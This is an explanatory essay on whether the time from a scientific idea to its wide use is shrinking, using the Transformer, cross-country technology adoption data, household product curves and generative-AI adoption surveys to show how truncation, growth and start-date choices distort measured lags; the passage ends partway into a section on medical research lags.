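# Is the time from a scientific idea to its wide use getting shorter? The evidence, and the case of AI

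## What counts as an idea, its spread and a shorter lag

Diffusion is the spread of an idea, method or product among people or organisations after it first appears. Economists, historians and marketing researchers have measured it for decades, and many people believe it keeps getting faster. Supporters of that belief often cite the telephone, because the landline took decades to reach half of American households and the cellphone took five years or less. Reaction Wheel's blog essay *The Illusion of Acceleration* disputes the comparison, because a cellphone buyer in the 1990s could ring everyone who already had a telephone, while the first landline buyers had hardly anyone to ring. People hold the same belief about scientific ideas, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), where a method can seem to go from paper to product within months.

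Checking the belief requires measuring lags. A lag is the time between two dated events in an idea's history, such as its first publication and its first wide use. Whoever measures a lag chooses the two events, and that choice can make the measured lag several times longer or shorter.

### One idea, many lags

Most of today's large language models are built on the Transformer, a neural-network design that Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in June 2017 as a method for machine translation. Five months later, Ahmed, Keskar and Socher (2017) at Salesforce modified the design in *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation* and reported a gain of half a BLEU point on a standard English-to-German test. BLEU is an automatic score for how closely a machine's translation matches a human one.

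In December 2017 Amazon's translation toolkit, *Sockeye*, included its own implementation of the Transformer, which outscored every other model in the developers' comparison of toolkits. The English-to-Czech experiments in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (April 2018) used Google's own code, Tensor2Tensor, rather than a new implementation, and took about four years of computing time on graphics processors. In June 2018, in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues rebuilt the larger version of the model in Facebook's software and scored 26.4 BLEU on a validation set, matching the original.

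Wide use came soon after, at least among translation researchers. WMT, the field's main annual conference, runs a news translation contest. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) counted 29 systems built on the Transformer among the entries for the October 2018 edition, compared with four built on an older neural design, three on phrase-based statistics and two on hand-written rules.

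So the Transformer's lag is 5 months to the first of these follow-ups, 10 to the Czech experiments and 16 to dominance of a contest. The lag to first reproduction depends on what counts as reproduction. If a working reimplementation is enough, the lag is six months, to *Sockeye*. If another group has to match the published result, the Facebook score is the safer evidence, and the lag is twelve months. These are all publication dates, so the work itself happened somewhat earlier in each case. The 29 contest entries show wide use by one research community, but not by translators, companies or the public, who each started using the Transformer later.

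The step to superhuman performance has no agreed date. In the official evaluation at WMT 2018, a Transformer from Charles University in Prague scored higher than human translators from English into Czech. Researchers soon refuted the claim that it translated better than humans, because part of the source text was itself a translation, the judges saw sentences in isolation, and the judges were not translators. The organisers fixed some of these problems, and new claims followed in 2019. Toral (2020) retested those claims in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, with fuller context and with professional translators among the judges. He counted a machine as superhuman if judges rated it significantly better than a human, and as at parity if they found no significant difference. None of the superhuman claims held up, and the only parity claim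 that did was for English to German.

The result of his German-to-English test depended on who judged it and which human translation the machine was compared with. Two professional translators rated the machine level with one human translation and clearly below a second. A third judge, who was not a translator, preferred the machine's version to both human ones. A timeline of the Transformer could therefore list "superhuman translation" at 16 months or leave it out, and readers who saw only the timeline would not know that the decision was close.

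### The S-shaped curve

"Wide use" is a level that somebody picks on a curve. Plot the share of eventual users who have taken up a product against time, and the result usually looks like a stretched S: nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, flat again at the top. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve,

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where P is the share that has adopted by time t, m is the date at which half have adopted, and b sets the steepness. The share grows at the rate b × P × (1 − P). That is users multiplied by non-users, which is what one would expect if people take up a product after meeting someone who has it. Early on there are few users to copy. Late on there are few people left to do the copying. At 50 percent the curve climbs about 25 times as fast as it does at 1 percent.

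The formula separates how long a product takes to catch on from how fast it then spreads, both of which are casually called "speed". The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/b years whatever the value of m, so a product may wait decades to take off and then spread quickly, or start at once and spread slowly. Suppose one invention needs 15 years to reach 10 percent of its users and five more to reach 90 percent, while another reaches 10 percent after two years and needs a further 18. Both take 20 years to reach 90 percent. A historian interested in neglected ideas would call the second one quicker, while a manufacturer planning next year's output would say the first.

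Marketing researchers mostly measure how quickly ownership of a product rises. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996, defines speed as the time from one level of ownership to a higher one and uses b to measure it. Reaction Wheel's essay simply counts the years between two levels. Radio went from 10 to 25 percent of American households in six years, television in four and the personal computer in nine. Going from 25 to 75 percent took radio six years, television five and the personal computer fifteen. By these figures the personal computer, the newest of the three, spread the slowest, but they leave out the time each product took to reach its first 10 percent.

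They are also a reason not to rely too heavily on the formula. On a logistic curve that ends at 100 percent, the climb from 25 to 75 percent takes exactly twice as long as the climb from 10 to 25. The two climbs took the same time for radio and nearly the same time for television.

### How a constant lag comes to look shorter

Researchers who agree on the two events, and on which part of the curve to time, still face a harder problem. They can date everything correctly and still find a steep fall in lags where none exists.

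Suppose every idea takes 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 years to get from first publication to wide use, with each lag equally likely. The mean lag is always 15 years. In 2026 an observer lists all the ideas that have reached wide use, groups them by year of publication and averages the lags in each group.

| Year of publication | Lags that have ended by 2026 (years) | Mean lag seen (years) | Share of the ideas seen |
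|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 15 | 100% |
| 2005 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 12.5 | 80% |
| 2010 | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 2015 | 5, 10 | 7.5 | 40% |
| 2020 | 5 | 5 | 20% |

The mean lag falls by two thirds in thirty years, even though ideas are spreading no faster. Four fifths of the ideas from 2020 have not yet reached wide use, and some will take another two decades, so a list of ideas already in wide use omits them. Statisticians call this right truncation. An observer can only record lags that have already ended, so the slow cases are missing from recent cohorts, where a cohort is all the ideas that first appeared in the same period.

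Epidemiologists have had to take the problem seriously because they estimate delays during outbreaks. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of the time from infection to symptoms for COVID-19 in early 2020. The mean was 3.49 days without correction and 4.69 days with it, which raised the implied quarantine from ten days to fourteen. The paper also notes that the uncorrected mean can be up to half too low in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays.

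*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* raises the point that matters most for claims of acceleration. Truncation barely affects the early cases but can remove many of the recent ones, so the bias is worst when an analyst uses calendar time to explain the length of the delay, as a claim that lags are shrinking does. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo report that adoption lags fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. By 2026, nobody could have observed a 50-year lag for a technology in the later group. The fall may well remain after accounting for truncation, but this needs to be checked.

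Dropping the newest cohorts helps only if it removes enough of them. In the example, the distortion reaches back 25 years, the length of the longest lag, but in real data nobody knows the longest lag in advance.

### When the number of ideas grows

Grouping ideas by the year they reached wide use, then looking back to see when each began, avoids truncation because every lag in the sample has ended. If the number of new ideas is the same each year, this method gives the correct mean lag of 15 years.

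The number of new ideas is rarely the same each year. Let it double every five years, with the lags exactly as before. The ideas that took five years come from a crop half the size of today's. Those that took ten years come from a crop a quarter the size, and so on back through 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The mean lag among completed cases is therefore

(5 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/4 + 15 × 1/8 + 20 × 1/16 + 25 × 1/32) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) = 8.91 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 9.2 years.

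The true mean lag is still 15 years. Short lags are overrepresented in the sample because they belong to ideas from more recent years, when there were more ideas.

While growth is steady, the measured mean lag stays at 9.2 years, which is wrong but shows no trend. A false trend appears when growth speeds up. Suppose the number of new ideas is constant until 2000 and doubles every five years from then on. Ideas that reach wide use in 2005 still show a mean lag of 15 years. The figure falls to 13.3 for 2010, 11.1 for 2015 and 9.7 for 2020, and settles at 9.2 by 2025. This looks like a gradual, believable acceleration, but only the number of new ideas has changed. Any field that has recently begun to publish much more is open to this error, and AI is an obvious candidate.

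Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, give the general rule, using the interval between a person being infected and infecting someone else. If f(t) is the true distribution of intervals and cases grow at the exponential rate r, the intervals observed by looking back from new cases have a distribution proportional to e^(−rt) × f(t). Doubling every five years means r ≈ 0.139 per year, so e^(−rt) gives the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 at lags of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years. In the simplest epidemic model they treat, with each patient infecting two others on average, the mean interval observed by looking back is half the true mean.

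The error reverses when numbers fall. Charniga and colleagues point out that long delays are over-represented in a declining epidemic. By the same logic, ideas in a declining field would seem to be spreading more slowly even if each one spread as fast as before.

### Hindsight and the choice of a start date

In both examples, every idea eventually reaches wide use. Most real ideas don't, and nobody writes histories of those.

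People choose the Transformer as an example because it succeeded. The Salesforce variant from November 2017 also did well by ordinary standards. It beat the original on the usual tests, and Alibaba used it in its 2018 contest entry. But most popular histories of AI leave it out, along with whatever else translation researchers proposed that autumn. People give an idea a start date only after it has succeeded.

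A lag computed from such a list measures how quickly successful ideas spread, but not how likely a new idea was to succeed. Successful ideas can spread quickly even while a new idea's chance of success falls. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, for example, Pan (2026) found that recent reinforcement-learning methods entering major training software typically did so within about a month, while the share of new methods that entered within 180 days fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percent.

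Hindsight also biases comparisons between old and new ideas. Historians have had a century to find forgotten precursors of radio and push back the date it began, but nobody has yet looked for the precursors of last year's ideas. And the only successes visible so far among last year's ideas are the ones that spread quickly. Both effects make the old lags look longer compared with the new ones.

The lag also depends on which start date is chosen. Counting from June 2017, the Transformer took 16 months to dominate the translation contest. Its inventors presented it at a conference in December 2017, and counting from then gives ten months, but the Salesforce improvement had already come out by that date. One could also argue that the real idea was attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others. The older neural systems in the 2018 contest already used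 attention, and Bojar and colleagues trace the design of those systems to a 2014 paper. The Transformer kept attention and dropped much of the rest of that design. Counting from 2014, the same success took about four years.

These dates are all correct, but they belong to ideas of different sizes, and mixing sizes in one comparison is misleading. The telephone comparison has this problem because the landline was a new technology that needed wires in every street, while the cellphone was a new product within a technology that most homes already had. Reaction Wheel's essay makes the same distinction between adopting a technology and adopting a product. Analysts can similarly date the idea behind an AI milestone from either the first paper on an algorithm or the first program to attempt the task. An analyst who dates old ideas from the laboratory and new ones from the product launch will find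 a shorter lag whether or not ideas are spreading faster.

Researchers can guard against choosing start dates that favour one result by writing down a rule for the start date before looking at any lags, then applying it to every idea, old and new. If a second reasonable rule reverses the result, the result reflects the choice of rule rather than a change in the lag.

### Fixed windows and survival curves

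The simplest way to correct for truncation is to follow every cohort for the same length of time, for example by measuring the share of its ideas that reached wide use within five years of publication. In the worked example, that share is 20 percent for 1990, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, so the false acceleration disappears. The ideas of 2023 can't be included until 2028, when five years will have passed.

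A fixed window like this can detect a real change. If lags had halved for recent ideas, to 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 years, the share within five years would have risen from 20 to 40 percent. But the window misses any reduction that leaves a lag longer than the window itself. If all the 25-year lags had fallen to 15 years and the others had stayed the same, the share within five years would still have been 20 percent.

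The share also needs a denominator that includes the failures. That requires a list of ideas drawn up without regard to how they turned out, such as every paper on a subject from a given quarter, which takes more work than collecting famous cases. A full list also includes the slow ideas that a list of successes leaves out, such as one still not in wide use after six years. Charniga and colleagues insist on this distinction. An unfinished case that the observer knows about is right-censored, and statisticians have good tools for that. If the analyst discards the unfinished cases, the data are truncated, as they are in a list of successes.

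Measuring the share of all ideas that reach wide use, including in the total those that never spread, can also mislead. If a field starts to publish many more minor papers, that share will fall even if good ideas spread as fast as before. A careful study therefore reports the number of successes as well as the share, and uses the same definition of an idea throughout.

Survival analysis makes fuller use of the same data. Medical statisticians developed much of it to study how long patients live, which explains the name. Its central object is the survival function,

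S(t) = the probability that the lag is longer than t.

S(t) is the share of ideas not yet in wide use t years after publication. It starts at 1 and falls as ideas come into wide use. In the worked example, S is 0.8 after five years, 0.6 after ten, 0.4 after fifteen, 0.2 after twenty and zero after twenty-five.

An observer in 2026 can recover this curve without waiting for the slow ideas to finish. The usual method, named after Kaplan and Meier, moves forward one age at a time and counts only the ideas that have been under observation long enough. Take 100 ideas from each of the five cohorts in the table:

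- At age five, all 500 ideas count and 100 succeed, so 4/5 go on waiting.
- At age ten, the 2020 cohort is too young to count. Of the 320 ideas still waiting in the other four cohorts, 80 succeed and 3/4 go on waiting.
- At age fifteen, the 2015 cohort has dropped out as well. Of 180 ideas, 60 succeed and 2/3 remain.
- At age twenty, 40 of 80 succeed and half remain.
- At age twenty-five, only the ideas of 1990 are old enough, and the last 20 of them succeed.

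Multiplying the fractions in turn gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which is the true curve. The area under it is 5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 15 years, the true mean. This calculation includes the young ideas by using the fact that they had not succeeded yet.

Pooling the cohorts like this assumes that nothing changed between them, which is the point in dispute. To test for acceleration, the analyst draws a separate curve for each cohort and compares them only up to the age the younger one has reached. If the younger cohort's curve falls faster, that is evidence of a shorter wait. When many ideas never succeed, the curve levels off above zero and the mean lag is not finite. If fewer than half succeed, there is no median either, so it makes sense to report the share that succeeds by a given age.

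Sometimes only the successes are on record. Epidemiologists can still correct for truncation by dividing the probability of each lag by the probability that a lag is short enough to have ended by now. Charniga and colleagues warn against combining this with the correction for growing numbers, because the two overlap and together make the estimate too long. The correction also has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. In the worked example, the successes from 2010 show lags of 5, 10 and 15 years in equal numbers, but the record would be the same if no idea ever took longer than 15 years.

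## How long countries, households and firms take to adopt new technology

The longest record of adoption lags comes from economists studying why some countries are so much richer than others. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) reports a mean of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so few lags were close to the average.

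The draft also reports that lags shortened by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, at almost the same rate before and after 1950. If that is right, the acceleration began about two centuries ago, and computers explain little of it. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because at that rate a 15-year lag would disappear in about 35 years.

### Reading a start date off a curve

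No archive records the year each country first used electricity or the telegraph, so Comin and Hobijn estimated starting dates from cruder data. They looked at how yearly totals changed over time, such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships or the number of cars on the road.

They assume that use of a technology grows fastest, in percentage terms, just after it arrives. In their model a technology is a string of versions, each a little better than the last, and a country gains most from an extra version when it has only a few. Growth then tapers off in a predictable way. For each country and technology they fitted

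m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)] + error,

where m is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, y is the logarithm of GDP, y − l is the logarithm of GDP per head, and T is the year the technology arrived. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The 0.3 and 0.7 come from outside estimates of manufacturers' markups and of labour's share of income.

The arrival date T can be estimated from how quickly the curve flattens, because the slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T). That slope is 0.2 a year five years after arrival and 0.02 a year after fifty years. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the country started. The curve's height doesn't affect the estimated date, because β₁ accounts for it. Comin and Hobijn fitted the American data first, because they trusted those most, and then used the same β₂ and β₃ for every other country, so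 they had only β₁ and T left to estimate for each.

For steam and motor ships, with their invention dated to an American patent of 1788, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had a larger fleet than Argentina despite its later arrival date.

The lag is better read as how far behind a country was in using a technology than as the time until its first use. Mitsubishi was already running merchant steamships in Japan in the 1870s. The 1901 date means that Japan's fleet grew, over the whole period, roughly as the model predicts for a country that started then. Even so, the fit is poor, because the Second World War destroyed most of the fleet.

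The method also fails often. For 394 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it estimated that the technology arrived more than ten years before it was invented. Some of those countries had noisy data, some had gone through civil war or decolonisation, and some had no figures until long after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases, along with imprecise estimates, and based their results on the remaining 836.

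### Arriving sooner, used less

Knowing when a technology arrived in a country tells us little about how much people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates both from the bend and height of each technology's adoption curve, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. The mean lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years. Lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gap in arrival times narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use, meaning how much of a technology a country uses relative to its income, widened.

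In an earlier version, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in adopting steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in adopting personal computers. But the gap in intensity of use, measured in logarithms, was larger for computers (1.6) than for ships (0.9). If those are natural logarithms, as is usual in economics, Britain used about two and a half times as much shipping relative to its income as Indonesia did, and the United States about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

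Across all 25 technologies, intensity outside the West averaged 47 percent of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Adoption lags can therefore fall steadily while poor countries get less and less out of each new technology relative to rich ones.

### How much of the fall is truncation

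All of these estimates use only lags that had ended by the time the data stopped, so right truncation could produce some of the fall. The best material for checking this is in a working paper by Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization, which includes the spread of lags for every technology and shows where the data end. They extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. They estimate that the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, or by two thirds over a century. In rich countries alone, it shrinks by 0.7 percent a year, or about half over a century.

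| Technology | Counted from | Countries kept | Mean lag (years) | 99th percentile of lags (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 38 | 119 | 180 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 38 | 75 | 131 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 89 |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 103 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 39 | 28 | 71 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 35 | 56 | 68 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 19 |
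| Electric cars | 1973 | 21 | 37 | 40 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 12 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 4 |

The internet row is the most doubtful. Comin and Hobijn used data up to 2003 and left out any country with ten or fewer yearly observations of a technology. That rule excluded a country that went online in 1998, fifteen years after the starting date, and limited internet lags to about ten years. Fink and colleagues built on the same dataset, and their internet lags stop at ten. Lags for personal computers could reach about 20 years under the rule, and they stop at 19. The mean internet lag of 6 years therefore reflects both how quickly countries adopted the internet and when the data end.

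Truncation affects the data on older technologies much less, because a lag of 80 or 90 years had time to end. Counting adoptions within the same number of years after each invention makes the comparison fair. Within 53 years of invention, nine in ten of the countries in the sample had adopted passenger aviation, but fewer than half had adopted rail freight, which had a median lag of 77 years. Truncation can't explain that difference. However, the comparison covers only the countries left after filtering, about 40 for each technology, and they may not be typical.

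Even some of the older lags look odd. The median lag and the 99th percentile are both 69 years for tractors and both 51 years for fertiliser, which puts the arrival of each in 1961 in many countries. The United Nations' agricultural statistics begin in that year, so these lags probably reflect when the data start rather than when farmers first used the technology.

Fink and colleagues also report that the decline sped up, from 0.9 percent a year for technologies invented before 1990 to 5.7 percent for those invented later. The later group consists of 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one technology, mobile networks. The researchers date each generation from its first commercial launch, in Finland, Japan and Norway respectively, but they date solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and electric cars from a prototype of 1973. For mobile networks, they also counted people living within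 range of a signal, whether or not those people owned a phone. A country can reach that kind of adoption when a few operators put up masts. The acceleration after 1990 probably reflects these choices more than a change in how fast inventions spread.

Their summary figure of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000 also seems inconsistent with their estimates. The only technologies in that group are 3G and 4G, with estimates of 7 and 2 years.

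Solar power and electric cars go against the trend. Solar's mean lag is longer than electricity's, although solar came seven decades later. Solar power and electric cars both had to become cheap enough to compete with something that already worked, and how long that takes cannot be predicted from the date of invention.

The fall in adoption lags between the railway age and the mid-twentieth century appears to be real, at least for countries with usable records. For technologies invented since about 1970, we can't tell from these data whether lags are shorter or only look shorter because the records cover fewer years.

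### From the first buyer to most homes

The economists' lag ends when a technology arrives in a country. Popular charts of household adoption measure what happens next, usually until half of American homes own the product or a quarter of the population uses it. In a widely copied chart from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the number of years each invention took to reach a quarter of Americans: 35 for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and 7 for the web.

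In his Reaction Wheel essay on the illusion of acceleration, Jerry Neumann objects that such charts compare unlike products. Their starting dates are not comparable either. Kurzweil counts radio from 1897, when it was a way of sending telegraph signals without a wire. Counting from 1920, when American stations began regular commercial broadcasting, cuts radio's time from 31 years to eight. He counts the web from 1991, but the internet underneath it goes back to a research network that first linked computers in 1969. Counting from then raises the web's time from seven years to 29, which would mean radio spread much faster than the web.

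Marketing researchers have mostly avoided arguments over starting dates by leaving out each product's first years. Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* measures how fast ownership of household goods rises once 5 percent of homes have them. The estimated time for a product to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual maximum ownership halved, from 13.8 years for one that reached 5 percent of homes in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980.

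He then allowed for Americans' greater spending power, changes in unemployment, shifts in the make-up of the population and differences between the products, and found no remaining trend in speed. The acceleration was still real, since a manufacturer in 1980 could expect a new product to spread through homes faster than one in 1946 could. But the finding counts against the idea that people have simply become quicker to take up whatever is new. The results for the newest products are also less reliable, because their ceilings were estimated from curves that were still rising, and a ceiling set too low makes a product seem to have spread faster than it did.

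The reported change is even larger for a separate kind of diffusion, firms copying one another's products. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the first seller had the market to itself for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The truncation problem fully applies here, because a product from 1986 could show a wait of at most 15 years by the time of publication, and a product that still had no competitor was unlikely to have become a major one. The 3.4-year figure is therefore likely to be too low, but the fall probably isn't all bias, since better-informed rivals and engineers who change jobs are plausible causes.

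### Generative AI at the same age

Comparing technologies at equal ages removes the truncation problem, and economists have done this for generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request. The main American source is a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Its first version found that 39.4 percent used generative AI about two years after OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 (reported in the Harvard student newspaper by Delcid, Gao and Jeon, 2024). The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer took three years to reach that share. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), a later edition, put generative AI use at 54.6 percent three years after ChatGPT's launch.

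The newest figures are from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series that rises from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The first version had a lower figure for the starting quarter, 39.4 percent in August 2024, but the difference of about five points is too small to affect the comparison with 20 percent.

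Other surveys broadly agree on the direction. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of all adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. The comparison is rough because Pew asked in 2024 whether people had *ever used* a chatbot and in 2026 whether they *ever use* one. Pew's total is lower partly because it includes people over 65, of whom 23 percent use chatbots.

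The comparison with older technologies depends on the start date chosen for each one. Bick and his co-authors count from the first mass-market product. For the personal computer they use IBM's 1981 model, although Apple, Commodore and Tandy had been selling ready-made home computers since 1977. Starting in 1977 would make adoption of the personal computer look even slower. Adoption of generative AI would also look slower if counted from the research, because the Transformer dates from June 2017 and was already seven years old at the time of the August 2024 survey.

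Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in the June 2025 version of their main paper, conclude that people adopted generative AI faster overall than either the personal computer or the internet, but that they adopted it at work only as fast as the personal computer. The early users of the two technologies were also similar in education and occupation. The personal computer of the early 1980s was expensive and awkward, and someone had to buy it and put it on a desk, whereas workers could open a chatbot in a browser tab. The similar pace at work is therefore evidence against the idea that forty years of progress made people generally quicker to adopt new tools.

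### Why a free chatbot spreads quickly

ChatGPT spread between countries very quickly. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States supplied more than 70 percent of its traffic at launch but only about 25 percent a month later. Their measure of lag, the time a technology takes to arrive in a country, is therefore close to zero for ChatGPT. They also cite roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a much lower figure of 100 million weekly users that November, and 800 million in October 2025. The fivefold gap between the 2023 figures shows how much the total depends on whom one counts, since a monthly count of website visitors includes many people who don't use the site every week.

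A household could not have a telephone or electric light until a company had run a wire to it. Someone who wanted to try ChatGPT in December 2022 usually already had a device and an internet connection. OpenAI charged nothing for the basic service and ran the model remotely. The decades people spent acquiring computers, phones and internet access are counted in the adoption lags of those technologies, but not in ChatGPT's.

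Van den Bulte's results suggest that the need for infrastructure delays adoption mainly before a product takes off. Among the household goods he studied, those that needed heavy investment in infrastructure, such as radio, television and the cellular phone, spread faster than the others once they had reached 5 percent of homes. A free product on existing devices avoids the early delay, so its advantage is largest in comparisons that start at launch. ChatGPT's speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI product that needs new hardware, such as a household robot, would spread.

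### Firms, and what counts as use

Surveys of firms give lower numbers, and the official American survey changed its question in late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of that year. The Bureau had previously asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and a little under 10 percent said yes in August 2025. In November it began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounts. Adoption therefore appears to nearly double in a few months, mostly because of the new wording.

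Adoption by firms rose under both the old question and the new one. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 under the old question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new one, or about 35 percent a year. Percentage growth may be slowing, as one would expect on an S-shaped curve, but a comparison between two different questions is weak evidence of this.

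The 18 percent figure is one of three estimates of AI adoption for late 2025. Allen puts use of generative AI at work at about 41 percent of workers in November, and TechInformed, a trade publication, reports an Atlanta Fed estimate that 78 percent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. These can all be true. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each, and most firms are small. An estimate weighted by employees counts all the bank's staff, even if only one department uses AI. Some employees also use a chatbot without telling their manager, and some executives may exaggerate their firm's use of AI to sound up to date.

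All of these surveys count users, including people who may use the technology very little. A computer user in 1984 typically worked at a machine that they or an employer had paid more than a thousand dollars for, and had a reason to keep using it, whereas a user of generative AI may only ask it for a recipe once a month. When a tool is free to try, a high adoption rate is weaker evidence that people find it valuable, because they can stop as easily as they started. How often they use it is better evidence. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, in which half used AI at work, but only 28 percent used it at least a few times a week and 13 percent used it daily.

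Some of the error also understates AI use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* points out that people may not report AI built into other software, such as autocomplete. Someone who uses such a tool every day may sincerely answer that they don't use AI.

A firm depends on a technology, rather than just using it often, when it has rearranged its work so that losing the technology would stop the work. No survey measures this directly, but generative AI use in most jobs still looks too limited to amount to dependence. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent of them. People in the same occupation therefore often differ over whether to use it at all, which would be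 strange if the job depended on it. The June 2025 paper by Bick and his co-authors estimates that generative AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of all work hours and saved time equal to 1.4 percent of hours, although nearly 40 percent of working-age adults were already using it by then.

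## From scientific result to patent, medicine or product

The national adoption lags start at a technology's invention, but many inventions rest on research that was already years old. In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) surveyed research executives at 76 major American manufacturers about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives judged that, without recent academic research, their firms would have developed 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes at least a year later or not at all. For these innovations, an average of 7.0 years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. The average was 4.2 years for instruments, 7.0 for information processing, 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals.

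Where an innovation needed several findings, Mansfield counted from the last one, which leaves out any time the earlier ones spent waiting. He also defined "recent" research as work done within 15 years of the product's launch, so no lag in his survey could be longer than that. This makes the survey poorly suited to detecting changes in the lag. If a finding that would once have taken 18 years to reach the market now took 14, it would enter the sample and raise the average. The survey also omits findings that no firm used, so the seven-year average covers only research that succeeded.

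Mansfield compared his result with an earlier study by Gellman, who had found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations between 1953 and 1973. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gellman covered more industries and included lags of more than 15 years, which Mansfield excluded. Including those longer lags should have raised Gellman's average, but it was barely higher than Mansfield's. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the lag shrank between the 1950s and the 1980s.

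Mansfield's 1998 update of *Academic research and industrial innovation* repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994. It found that the time from basic research to innovation had fallen, according to *The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007). This is direct evidence of acceleration, but it comes from only two surveys. The 1991 average has a standard error of about 0.6 years. If the second survey was equally precise, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.7 years for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

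The mix of industries also changed. Mansfield replaced oil, for which he had too little data to calculate a lag, with machinery. His 1991 average gave each industry equal weight, so adding an industry with a lag as short as that of instruments would have lowered it from 7.0 to 6.6 years, even if no other industry's lag had changed.

Martin and Tang also warn that such surveys cover mainly large firms and depend on managers whose knowledge may be incomplete. Lags in Mansfield's data were longer at larger firms, and in Gellman's data, firms with fewer than 100 employees produced almost 60 percent of the innovations based on academic research. A survey of major firms may therefore overstate the usual lag.

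A new product does little for the economy until many firms use or copy it. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) tested how well the accumulated output of academic science explained productivity in manufacturing industries, and found an effect after roughly 20 years. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries.

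Adams's estimates don't show whether the lag is changing, although they indicate how long it is. They avoid one weakness of Mansfield's survey, because a measure of accumulated science doesn't depend on tracing successful products back to their origins. But they can't show how many findings failed, or how long any particular finding took.

### Seventeen years in medicine

Writers on medical research often say that a finding takes 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three separate sources for the number, which had measured different things.

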